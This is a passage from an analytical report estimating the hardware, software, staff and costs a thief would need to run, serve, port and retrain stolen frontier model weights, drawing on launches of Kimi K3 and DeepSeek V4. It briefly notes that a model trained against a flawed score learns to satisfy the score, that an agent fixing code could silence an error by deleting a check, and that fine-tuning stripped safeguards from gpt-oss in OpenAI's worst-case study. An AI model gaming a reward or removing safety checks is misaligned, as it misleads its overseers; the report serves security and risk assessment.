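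The H100 result is so poor partly because an H100 has to expand four-bit numbers before multiplying them, whereas the B300 and its relatives can multiply them directly. Slow connections probably mattered as much. Hyperstack linked its four servers with ordinary Ethernet, and in its set-up the chips have to exchange results in every layer. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of network and work-sharing method. On average, communication took up 89% of the time. The fastest combination finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.55. These are simulated times, but they suggest that someone who collects enough chips without good links between them will get only a small fraction of their speed.

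At the prices in the table, a lone user of eight GB300s with speculative decoding pays about as much for output as the public does. On 30 July, every company selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter charged at least $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. The earlier example's $444 per million for a lone user now looks too high for an operator with the latest chips and well-tuned software, and too low for anyone with older chips and slow links. Lambda's sixteen B200s roughly break even for an owner. The mixture of input and output in Lambda's test would cost $5.40 per million tokens at OpenRouter's lowest prices, and $5.15 on the chips at SemiAnalysis' ownership cost. Anyone renting the chips would pay more to run K3 than to buy its output.

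Agents are a harder test because they reread their long histories at every step. SemiAnalysis's continuous benchmark, InferenceX, replays recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using the coding agent Claude Code. The median step takes in 142,000 tokens and produces 444, and the median session has 65 steps. *InferenceX, explained*, a summary of the results by the vendor Morph, reports that K3 on B300s processed 6,083 tokens a second per chip at $0.10 per million tokens, at a speed of 50 tokens a second per user. At 200 tokens a second per user, throughput fell to 2,027 tokens a second per chip and the cost rose to $0.31 per million.

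These costs look tiny because nearly all the tokens counted are history that the model rereads at each step, so cost per session is a better measure. At the B300s' rate of $0.10 per million tokens, a session with the median number of steps, each of median length, would cost about 93 cents. The same session would cost about $4.50 at Moonshot's own prices if 95% of the input were cached. On Hyperstack's H100s, producing the output alone would take 83 minutes and cost $88. A run of 100 million tokens, the budget AISI allowed for its simulated network attack, would cost about $10 on the B300s, compared with $6.67 in the earlier example.

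The example was too optimistic in having a hundred agents share sixteen chips. SemiAnalysis found that throughput on one B300 server stopped rising when more than eight sessions ran at once. The server had room for about 3.25 million tokens of history, and beyond that it kept discarding histories that it soon needed again. The share of input it could read from memory fell from a theoretical 95% to less than 10%. At eight agents per server, the 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face attack would need 1,200 chips instead of 192, and running them for five days at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $430,000 instead of $69,000.

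Better software could recover much of that. In the usual arrangement for K3, each of the eight chips keeps its own copy of part of every conversation's history, about 27 kilobytes per token. LMSYS describes a method that divides this history among the chips, so the same memory holds nearly eight times as much. Operators can also move idle histories to the server's main memory, which the launch software for both Nvidia and AMD chips supported. An operation on the scale of the Hugging Face attack would therefore probably cost between the two figures.

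SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.009 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second per user, about a tenth of K3's cost on the same chip and agent sessions. V4 Pro is a little over half the size of K3 and has about half the active parameters, so size explains only part of the gap. DeepSeek also designed V4 Pro to store long histories in a very compact form, and engineers had had three more months to tune the software for it. A stolen model is unlikely to be this cheap to run.

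Scale also reduces the cost. On GB200 racks, in a simpler test with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, SemiAnalysis put V4 Pro at $0.99 per million tokens with about 41 requests at once, $0.085 with about 1,800 and $0.057 with about 9,900, a 17-fold drop overall. Replies get slower as scale increases, because each round has to serve more people. In the agent sessions, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* reports that throughput per GB200 falls from 65,387 tokens a second when each user gets 100 tokens a second to 3,017 when each gets 200.

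Very large services also benefit from keeping all traffic between chips on fast links. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) summarises SemiAnalysis' results for the GB300 rack, whose 72 chips exchange data without using the slower network between servers. V4's output cost $0.156 per million tokens there, and eight-chip servers reached their limit much earlier. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for K3, and vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* advises several servers for real production traffic. At SemiAnalysis' ownership cost of $2.31 an hour per chip, a GB300 rack costs about $4,000 a day, or nearly $1.5 million a year. That is about nine times the cost of the minimum set, but the rack could serve far more than nine times as many people.

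At the start of March 2025, DeepSeek published the costs of running its V3 and R1 models, which have 671 billion parameters each. Over 24 hours, the service used an average of 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It took in 608 billion tokens, more than half of which DeepSeek had already processed and stored, and produced 168 billion. DeepSeek valued the chips at $2 an hour each, which comes to $87,072, or 52 cents per million output tokens with the cost of input included. Each chip averaged more than 1,000 output tokens a second, over fifty times as many as each B200 in Lambda's test of K3, although the H800 is an older chip. V3 and R1 are much smaller than K3, and DeepSeek also had enough users to keep its chips busy and engineers who had built the service around one model.

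### How a stolen closed model could differ

A closed model may be larger than K3. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters. At K3's average of just over half a byte per parameter, it would take up 2.6 terabytes, which is too much for one B300 server but fits on two. A model with 15 trillion parameters, the top of Li's range, would take up 8.4 terabytes and fit on four. A closed model could therefore need as few as one server or as many as four, a difference that matters to a lone intruder but hardly at all to a government.

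The number of bits per parameter could matter as much as the number of parameters. Moonshot trained K3 to work at four bits in the later stages of its development, so the published file is compact and the model loses little quality. Another developer might keep its weights at 16 bits, in which case a 4.7-trillion-parameter model would take up 9.4 terabytes and need five B300 servers to hold it. A thief could quantise the weights, but might need to do extra training to limit the loss of quality.

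K3's developers also wanted other people to run it. SemiAnalysis found it easier to get started with than DeepSeek V4 because Moonshot had provided better documentation and worked with the software teams before the release. A model built for Google's in-house accelerators would come without that support and would need new code to run on Nvidia's chips. The H100 tests show that even moving a model between two generations of Nvidia chips can make it run much slower.

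A thief may not lose much by lacking the developer's agent tools. Moonshot says that K3 works best with Kimi Code, its own coding agent, but K3 scored nearly the same with other agents on two benchmarks. On Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, it scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. On DeepSWE, a public set of software tasks, it scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a simple free agent. If closed models adapt to other agents equally well, a thief could replace the developer's agent tools with free ones.

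A less obvious problem is the format a model expects. Moonshot trained K3 on conversations that include its own earlier reasoning, and Hyperstack reports a warning on the model card that output may become very unstable if the software leaves that reasoning out. Many standard programs leave it out because they discard any part of a reply they do not recognise. Someone with a stolen model and no such warning would see the output get worse and have to work out why.

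## Engineering work and skilled people behind a working service

Hyperstack's engineers had K3 answering questions within an hour, but at only 5.8 tokens a second for one user on 32 chips. vLLM's developers got 331 tokens a second from eight chips. Newer chips account for part of that gap, and the rest comes from software and the people who write, tune and repair it.

### What serving software does

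A service for many people usually needs more than one server, even when the weights fit on one. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), an analysis by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains why for a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. When many people use such a model at once, their tokens go to nearly every expert, so the chips have to read close to the whole model in each round. The users' conversations also take up memory, so a single server may not have room for enough users to pay for itself.

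Operators therefore spread the experts over many chips, as in LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which used 128 H200s. Each chip holds only a few experts and processes all users' tokens for them, which keeps it busy and leaves more memory for conversations. But the chips have to exchange tokens in every layer, and chips with popular experts get more work than others. For V4, DeepSeek wrote a routine that does the arithmetic for some experts while the tokens for others are still in transit. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) cites DeepSeek's theoretical figure of a 1.92-fold speed-up on the smaller V4 Flash. At that figure, chips without the overlap would spend almost half their time on communication.

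Batching helps even on unsuitable hardware. A user who ran K3 on sixteen H200s reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model that it produced 16.8 tokens a second for one request and 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. The software also has to limit how many conversations it accepts. Umans, a self-funded company that sells access to open models, says in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that its first set-up, two B200 servers, could safely run only two agents at a time. With four or eight, the memory for conversations filled up almost completely and the agents stopped making progress.

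Umans also gave K3 a prompt of just over a million tokens, and the reply took 151 seconds to begin. A follow-up question took two seconds, because the software had kept its intermediate results. Those results sit on particular chips, so a follow-up that reaches a different chip has to start again unless the chips share a store. The software vendor Alauda reports in its documentation, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, that a shared store raised the reuse of earlier text from about 41% to 84%, which cut the amount the chips had to read afresh by almost three quarters. DeepSeek claims that 96% of its customers' requests draw on stored results, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka modellerini daha ucuza çalıştıran altyapı açık kaynak oldu*.

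Reading a prompt is mostly arithmetic, while writing a reply depends on how fast the chip can fetch weights from memory. If the same chips do both, one person's long prompt can freeze everyone else's replies. On a single B300 server, Umans measured freezes of up to 22 seconds, and cut the worst to 1.26 seconds by having the software alternate between small pieces of each job. It then used one B300 server for reading and another for writing. Together they produced 1,163 tokens a second for 64 users, and every user got at least 32 a second. This kept each user's speed steady but lowered total output to 582 tokens a second per server, from a peak of 907 when one server did both jobs.

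Faults matter more as a model spreads over more machines, because losing one server stops every conversation on the whole set. Umans therefore recommends several independent sets for a reliable service. Even a specialist like SemiAnalysis had its GB300 cluster down on the day of V4's release, and had to borrow two racks from the cloud company CoreWeave. DeepSeek's system for generating text during reinforcement learning logs each request token by token, so that an interrupted reply can continue without repeating any work. A lone operator can do without most of these safeguards. The H200 user's servers took 13 minutes to start. One person could tolerate that delay, but for a business it would be an outage.

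### What happened when V4 and K3 came out

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, and Shan and colleagues tracked its speed on each type of chip until 6 June. The free programs vLLM and SGLang ran V4 Pro on Nvidia's newer chips immediately, mostly without trouble. Nvidia's program, TensorRT-LLM, failed because one of its kernels, the small routines that carry out operations on a chip, was written for models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, as the smaller V4 Flash does. V4 Pro uses 7,168. A check in the code stopped the program with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check, and the program then ran without an error message but produced nonsense. Nobody noticed for a week, and SemiAnalysis's staff wrote the repair.

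AMD's chips did worse. LMSYS (2026) listed them among the hardware SGLang supported at launch, but a user of the MI355X got only one or two tokens a second, and AMD's in-house program could handle only one conversation at a time. In about a month, AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing general-purpose code with kernels written for the chip. In June, V4 Pro still would not run across several AMD servers. Nvidia's chips started from a better position and improved less, by about 1.7 times on the B200 over the six weeks. AMD's hundredfold gain was extreme because the starting point was so bad, but large early gains are common on its chips. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* records a 7.7-fold rise in 25 days for an earlier Moonshot model.

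Shan and colleagues say V4's improvement took "thousands of engineering hours". If that means 2,000 to 10,000 hours, it would take eight to 40 full-time engineers six weeks, at about 250 hours each. The work covered several programs on many types of chip, so someone with one type of chip would need to do only part of it.

Work on K3 started before its release. LMSYS built support for it in SGLang with Moonshot and Nvidia, and its acknowledgements also name AMD, Approaching AI, Baseten and Modal, including nine engineers from AMD and Approaching AI alone. The first working version produced 44 tokens a second for a single user. Fifteen rounds of tuning raised this about 2.5 times, to 113, without speculative decoding. The largest share of the gain, about 28 tokens a second, came from combining data exchange between the chips with other steps. A lone user could have managed with the first version.

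Umans had no advance access to K3 and no arrangement with Moonshot. It downloaded the weights when they were publicly released on 27 July, offered the model as a preview that day, and opened it to all customers on 1 August. Between those dates, it tested five server arrangements with two serving programs. It also tried speculative decoding, which had nearly quadrupled the speed for one user in LMSYS's test. Under a more realistic load of eight agent sessions at once, speculative decoding cut Umans's throughput by 27%, because the chips spent time checking predictions that they then discarded.

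Umans already handled a trillion tokens a week for other models, so it had the servers, the monitoring and the staff. It also credits SGLang and vLLM, which both supported K3 on the day of release, as "the actual reason" it could move so fast. The week Umans took is a good measure of how long an experienced team needs to turn a working program into a commercial service, but it doesn't include the time needed to write the program.

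Older chips were harder to get working. On the H200s, vLLM loaded 130 gigabytes of weights onto each chip where the user expected about 98, which left too little memory for conversations. Doubling the number of chips hardly helped, which suggested a fault in the software. SGLang worked after the user fixed two faults in the server setup, but it was still slow. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* put the H200 at 70 tokens a second per chip in replayed agent sessions, against 9,298 for AMD's MI355X at the same speed per user. The MI355X, which could barely run V4 in April, was thus 133 times as productive on K3 as the H200, which Nvidia had designed for this kind of work.

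### What the launches had that a theft would lack

Every one of these teams had the model's published code and a description of its design, and many also had early access. Developers normally give chip makers an early copy of a major model so that they can prepare their software, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026). Reuters' sources said in February that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a head start of several weeks on V4, but had given Nvidia and AMD no early access. V4 still ran on Nvidia's chips on the first day, which suggests that good general software and a published design can make up for a lack of early access. A stolen closed model would not come with a published design.

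The weights reveal part of what is needed to run a model. For K3, the names and sizes of the grids in the file would show how many layers there are and that most have 896 experts. They would not show how many experts the router picks for each token, because that is a setting in the code. The file also lacks the model's formulas and its conversation format, which K3 turned out to be sensitive to. For example, K3 has a new activation function, a curve that reshapes the numbers between multiplications, and the grid sizes may not reveal a choice like that.

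Large mistakes in any of this would be obvious because the output would be gibberish, but smaller ones may go unnoticed. An early version of LMSYS's speculative decoding for K3 calculated one quantity with a slightly different formula from the rest of the program. The output looked correct, but the model's internal state gradually drifted from its true value. LMSYS's engineers had the right formula to compare against. A thief who guessed wrong might end up with a somewhat worse model without realizing it.

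In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum discussion, one participant guessed that getting such a model to work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas it contains. The top of that range is hard to take seriously, but the work does depend on how much of the design is new. Existing software may need only small changes to run a closed model that closely resembles published ones, but someone has to rediscover each unpublished feature. The same participant recalled that Google's open Gemma model took outsiders a fair amount of work, even with a paper and a faulty program to start from.

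Participants in the discussion also thought it unlikely that a thief would get only the weights, since anyone who could reach them could probably reach some of the code. RAND's newer study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points to another source of the missing facts. It notes that weights can reveal some of a developer's innovations, and that the knowledge behind those innovations is also spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Experts consulted for the study rated spying through people, and leaks through careless staff, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states.

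Thieves who stole a laboratory's code would still have work to do, judging by DeepSeek's release of DeepInfer, the software that runs its own service, on 20 October 2026. *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (ServerNews) reports that the software supported a single model, V4.1 Flash, and no Nvidia chips older than the Blackwell generation (the B200 and its relatives). The smallest efficient set-up was 128 chips. DeepSeek held back the code that manages stored conversations and balances the load, which it said was too closely tied to its internal infrastructure. A thief might get the equivalent parts of a laboratory's code, but they would be just as closely tied to machines the thief doesn't have. *DeepSeek unveils open-source tool to cut AI operating costs for businesses* (Rai, 2026) quotes the head of a start-up that routes requests between models, who thought the release made hosting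 easier but said hosting still took computing power and expertise.

### Moving a model to different chips

Some closed models run mainly on chips that a thief would struggle to get in quantity. Google uses its own TPUs for Gemini, and Amazon's Trainium chips handle some of Claude's traffic. Both companies rent these chips out, but a thief who rented them would be running the stolen model in the data centre of a company with a strong reason to look for it.

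Weights are easy to move between types of chip because software can convert the numbers from one format to another, but engineers have to rewrite or adapt the kernels, the communication routines and the plan for dividing the model among chips. The model's design may also favour one type of chip. K3's four-bit weights suit a B300 but slow down an H100, and a model designed around TPUs could similarly favour those chips. Anthropic, unusually, runs Claude on several types of chip, including Nvidia's, so someone who stole its code along with the weights might also get a version for ordinary GPUs.

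V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best public example of such a move. It worked on the first day, and part of DeepSeek's own service has used Ascend chips since. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software was ready. DeepSeek had designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, and Huawei's engineers had weeks of early access to it. They wrote new kernels, including some that combine calculation with communication, and moved some of the scheduling onto small processors inside the chip. Long after the launch, on 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its programming tools and libraries. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that neither company could have done this alone, because Huawei has no frontier laboratory to test its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power elsewhere.

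On 1 December, DeepSeek published its production code for the Ascend 950, with figures from two hours of live service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports about 138 tokens a second for each reply, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, most of which were already stored. The model was V4.1 Flash, which is much easier to run than the 1.6-trillion-parameter Pro. An operator using this code still has to supply conversation storage and load balancing, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

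Three other Chinese chip makers, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, also had both V4 models running on release day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which says that chips other than Nvidia's used to lag by months. This shows that China has several teams that can move a large model to unfamiliar hardware, at least with the designer's cooperation. How soon they could do it with a stolen model would depend on how much of the design they had. The supply of Ascend chips is a separate limit.

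Training is harder than inference to move from Nvidia to Chinese chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chip makers have succeeded with inference but are struggling with training, which is far more complex. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays a Chinese news report that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the company had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. Huawei says DeepSeek did some of V4's training on its chips. A group with only Ascend chips could therefore probably run a stolen model well before it could adapt one.

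### How many people each level needs

Few launch accounts give a headcount. The middle column of this table lists what people have reported doing with published code. The right-hand column gives estimates for a stolen closed model. These are judgements and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| Level | On record, with published code | Judgement for a stolen closed model |
|---|---|---|
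| Run | One user got K3 working on sixteen H200s; Hyperstack's set-up took 52 minutes with a recipe | Two to five engineers, for days or weeks with the model's code and perhaps months without it |
| Serve | Umans went from download to general release in under a week, on a system it already ran; V4's tuning took thousands of hours | Five to ten people for a few hundred users; several dozen for a national service |
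| Adapt | LMSYS had training software for K3 ready at launch, after joint work with Moonshot | Five to twenty people, some with experience of training models this large |
| Extend | DeepSeek had a serious training failure despite its experienced staff | Several hundred people, including researchers |

The estimate for running a model assumes at least one person who writes kernels, one who understands the network between servers, and one who can read unfamiliar model code. These skills overlap, and a very good engineer might have all of them. The estimate for serving starts with the staff needed to keep one person on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so this takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and improving the service takes additional staff time. The estimate for a national service adds staff to run the machines to the eight to 40 people implied by the work on V4.

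There is less evidence for the adapting and extending levels. Fine-tuning a small model is a common skill, but training one that spans dozens of chips requires finding faults that appear only at that scale. The estimate for extending assumes something close to a frontier laboratory.

These engineers are expensive to hire. The teams behind vLLM and SGLang have each founded a company that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. A criminal group could rent the chips for a small operation more easily than it could hire several such engineers and trust them to keep quiet. A government could assign people from its national laboratories or companies.

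### Whether AI agents could do the work

All these estimates may be out of date if AI agents can do the engineering. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, a closed developer. According to SemiAnalysis, Tom Brown, who runs computing there, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software for Claude running on AMD's chips. A thief would face a similar task on unfamiliar hardware, but Brown had the original code and versions that already worked on other chips. Claude had to translate a known design, which a thief with only the weights would first have to reconstruct.

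Tuning suits agents better because a program's speed is easy to measure. Varadarajan and the start-up Wafer, which sells this kind of work, reported that Wafer's agent helped raise the speed of Kimi K2.5 for one user on AMD's chips from 22.5 to 255 tokens a second. This is the company's own claim, and it does not include how much its engineers contributed. Umans, a competitor, gave it some support by calling Wafer's results the best public figures it knew of for serving K3, though Wafer had used shorter prompts. Wafer's *Performance per dollar is getting faster and cheaper* says that a new model without support at launch can still take weeks of engineering on AMD's chips, but that agents are closing the gap. Ben Bajarin, an analyst interviewed by Reuters, thought that AI coding tools had cut the time to tune software for a chip "from months to weeks".

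Good coding agents were widely available in April 2026, yet the work on V4 still took thousands of hours. It is unclear from the accounts how much of the work agents did, so it might have taken far more hours without them. The TensorRT-LLM fault is more telling, because removing a check made the error message go away, and an agent trying to make the program run could easily do the same. Checking the result is also harder for a thief, who may have only the model's published benchmark scores, while a developer can compare a new version of its software with the old one. A thief could use those scores to detect a badly broken copy but might miss a small loss of quality.

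Agents are very cheap for the work they can do. At the earlier rate of 1.5 million tokens per human hour, 2,000 hours of engineering come to three billion tokens, or about $2,600 at the prices AISI paid for Opus. That rate comes from hacking tasks and may not hold for kernels. A thief banned from the closed models could use K3, which is free to download and close to the best of them at command-line tasks. The H200 user described the scripts that ran K3 as "generated", presumably by an AI model.

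A stolen model could also help improve its own software once it ran at all. At 44 tokens a second, the speed of SGLang's first working version of K3, it would write the output for an hour of human work in about six minutes, assuming one in a hundred of the tokens it processes is newly generated. Reading the input and waiting for tests would add to that time. But the model couldn't help fill the gaps that had kept it from running, so agents probably save a thief more time on tuning than on recovering a missing design.

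## Experiments in retraining very large models

A holder who wants a stolen model to behave differently has to train it further. Engineers have published training runs on two open-weight models large enough to compare with a closed frontier model. One has 744 billion parameters, and the other, K3, has 2.8 trillion. Each run used 64 chips for less than a day and cost at most a few thousand dollars. The people who ran the training had also written the software for it, so these runs make adaptation look easier than it is.

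### Memory and chip time

Running a model leaves its weights unchanged, while training it requires working out how each weight should change. A training program compares the model's output with the desired output and works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient, a number for every weight that gives the direction in which to adjust it. An optimiser then makes the adjustments. For every weight it keeps two running averages of past gradients, so that one odd example does not throw the model off course, and a more precise copy of the weight, because many adjustments are too small to register in 16 bits. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on free training software from RadixArk, the company behind SGLang, puts these three numbers at 12 bytes per parameter. For K3 they total 33.6 terabytes, compared with 1.56 terabytes for the file needed to run the model.

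LoRA avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Each expert in K3 contains grids of roughly 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 11 million each. In its K3 run, LMSYS used LoRA to add two thin grids beside each large one, 3,584 by 32 and 32 by 3,072. Their product is a full-size grid, but together they hold only 213,000 numbers. All the experts in a layer also shared one of the two thin grids, so by this arithmetic the trainable parameters came to about 1% of the model, or 28 billion.

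The table works this out for K3, assuming 16 bits for weights and gradients during training and chips with 288 gigabytes of memory.

| | Running | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1.56 TB | 5.6 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Added weights, gradients and optimiser's records | none | 0.4 TB | 39.2 TB |
| Total | 1.56 TB | 6 TB | 44.8 TB |
| Chips needed to hold it | 6 | 21 | 156 |

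All three chip counts are minimums, because they leave no memory for conversations or intermediate results. Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, notes that LoRA still has to load the whole frozen model and store the intermediate results for the backward pass. LMSYS's trainer took up about 155 gigabytes on each of its 64 chips as soon as it loaded, or about ten terabytes in all. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a similar rule of thumb that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, and LoRA only slightly more than running it. For K3, the gap between LoRA and running the model is larger because its published file is so compact.

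The two methods differ much less in chip-hours. LMSYS's LoRA run on K3 used 64 GB300s for 12 hours, or 768 chip-hours. That cost about $1,800 at SemiAnalysis' estimate for owning the chips, and renting them would cost perhaps twice as much. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, says LoRA needs about 67% of the computing of full fine-tuning. The same run with full fine-tuning would then take about 1,150 chip-hours if every extra chip stayed busy, or 1,900 if it tied up 160 chips for the same 12 hours, and would cost $2,600 to $4,400 at the same ownership rate. Most thieves could afford either method, but 160 chips joined by fast links are much harder to find than 64.

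LoRA seems to perform almost as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that it matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, even when the thin grids were a single number wide. It did worse when the training data held more information than the added parameters could absorb, and in some supervised tests when each update used a large number of examples. The largest model in the reinforcement learning tests had eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models with trillions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave the weights with very different structures, which suggests that models with equal test scores may still differ in other ways.

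### Learning from scored attempts

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on finished examples and can learn something from every token. In reinforcement learning, it gets only a score for each of its own attempts. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a score supplies about one bit of information, however long the attempt. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a great many attempts, all of which take compute to generate.

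RadixArk retrained GLM-5.2, the 744-billion-parameter model, on command-line tasks. Half of the 64 GB300s generated attempts while the other half trained the model. In each round, the software took eight attempts at each of eight tasks, compared the attempts at the same task, and adjusted the weights towards the better ones. This was full fine-tuning, and the optimiser's records took up 279 gigabytes per training chip, about all the memory the chip had, so the software kept them on disk and loaded them piece by piece. A typical round took 263 seconds, so 100 rounds took a little over seven hours and cost about $1,100 at the ownership rate. The average score rose from 0.44 to 0.56, but RadixArk does not claim this as an improvement, because a single run cannot rule out chance.

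Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer set up with the files for one task, and a test script marked the result. RadixArk took its tasks from a public collection. Someone with a more unusual aim would have to write the tasks and the scoring programs, and scoring errors are harmful because the model learns to satisfy the score. *TUDUM* (2026), which describes how a team adapted a 27-billion-parameter model to reason in Turkish, makes the same point about its own reward design. The LoRA stage of that project used only four H200s. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey of the method, cites a reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that cost about $9.

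At the scale of K3 or GLM-5.2, most of the difficulty is in the software. One program generates the model's attempts and another trains on them, and both must compute nearly the same results from the same weights. *Miles v0.1* gives an example from a mixture-of-experts model. The generating program sends a token to experts 2 and 7, but the training program rounds slightly differently and sends it to experts 2 and 8. Training then adjusts expert 8, which played no part in the output, instead of expert 7, which did. No error message appears, but the slightly damaged model generates the next round of attempts, and over a long run the training can collapse.

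A thief who had guessed part of a closed model's design would be especially vulnerable to this. An error in one formula might slightly reduce quality when the model runs, but if the training software had a different error, the mismatch would corrupt every round of training.

### The twelve-hour run on Kimi K3

LMSYS trained K3 for 60 rounds of 64 mathematics answers each and tested it on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students. K3 solved 13 (43.3%) before the training and 23 (76.7%) after it, and the score was still rising when the 12 hours ran out.

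The starting score is a poor measure of K3's mathematical ability because LMSYS capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, in training and in the test, and counted correct solutions that ran past the cap as wrong. K3 presumably reasons at greater length without a cap, so the run may mainly have taught it to reach its answers in fewer tokens. Training can shorten answers quickly. In another experiment in the RadixArk report, five rounds of training cut a 35-billion-parameter model's average answer from 14,070 tokens to 6,132, and its accuracy stayed the same within the margin of error.

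Ten more problems out of 30 is more than chance would normally produce, so K3 probably got better at mathematics under a tight limit. The result is weak evidence that a small team could make a frontier model more capable in general, but much better evidence that 64 chips and half a day are enough to change how a model of this size behaves.

The SGLang team was unusually well placed, with help from Moonshot and Nvidia, but it still had to write new training code for the model's nonstandard layers. The generating program needed up to 225 gigabytes on each chip and the training program needed 155. The two did not fit in memory together, so they took turns. The team built a set of checks before working on the training recipe. After every round, one check scored the same saved answer in both programs to confirm that the generating program was using the newly trained parameters. Anyone can read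 the K3 training code for free, but it would not work on a closed model with a different design.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

A thief might want to train a model in dangerous skills. OpenAI tested how far such training could go with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a chip budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They assumed this attacker could not have trained such a model from scratch. The budget is generous, since a million dollars would rent the chips for about 280 runs like the one on K3.

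The researchers trained one version for biology, giving it a web browser and a mix of public, in-house and synthetic questions, and another for hacking, on 264 competition challenges. They trained both with the software OpenAI uses to train its commercial reasoning models. The paper has five authors and thanks eight other people for help with training, tests or outside review. That total of thirteen fits the earlier estimate of five to twenty people for adapting a stolen model, though these thirteen started with working software.

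The biology version improved substantially, partly because the further training weakened the safeguards its developer had trained into it. It still scored below o3, an earlier closed model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by a point on that one. It was also worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests and found it about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

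The hacking version hardly improved. Its small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to overcome. Repeated attempts raised the success rate only slowly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many tries might suit someone searching published code for flaws, but would be conspicuous on a live network.

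The retrained gpt-oss was generally better at biology than other open-weight models of the time (R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), though often by a small margin or none. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other three, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's advantage. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI considers that a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

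For a stolen model, the more useful comparison is between gpt-oss before and after the training. The extra training helped where the developer had held the model back or where a new tool was useful, but did very little for skills the developer had already worked hard on. The same may well be true of a closed frontier model, which has had even more of that kind of training. But this is one study of a model far smaller than K3, and its authors say their data were thin, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software in the hacking set. If OpenAI struggled to collect good training tasks, a thief would presumably do no better.

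No laboratory or government institute appears to have repeated the exercise on a model the size of K3. The closest work is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart. They wrote it before Moonshot released the weights, so they presumably could not retrain the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment that compared another new model's hacking skills with those already available from similar open-weight models. The assessment found the model competent but clearly limited, and acknowledged that better agent tools would probably raise its scores. Such tests measure the capabilities an attacker would start with, but not how much a million dollars of further training would add.

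### From adapting to extending

The runs on K3, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss adapted those models rather than extending them. Extending a model takes much longer reinforcement learning across many kinds of task, as well as continued pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of new text.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from about 5.3 million scored attempts, by Thinking Machines Lab's count. Each of the K3 run's 3,840 attempts took a fifth of a chip-hour, so 5.3 million at the same rate would take 1.1 million chip-hours. The pre-training figures in the table are based on a standard rule of six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, with 104 billion active parameters for K3 and an assumed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second per chip. The costs are again for owning the chips.

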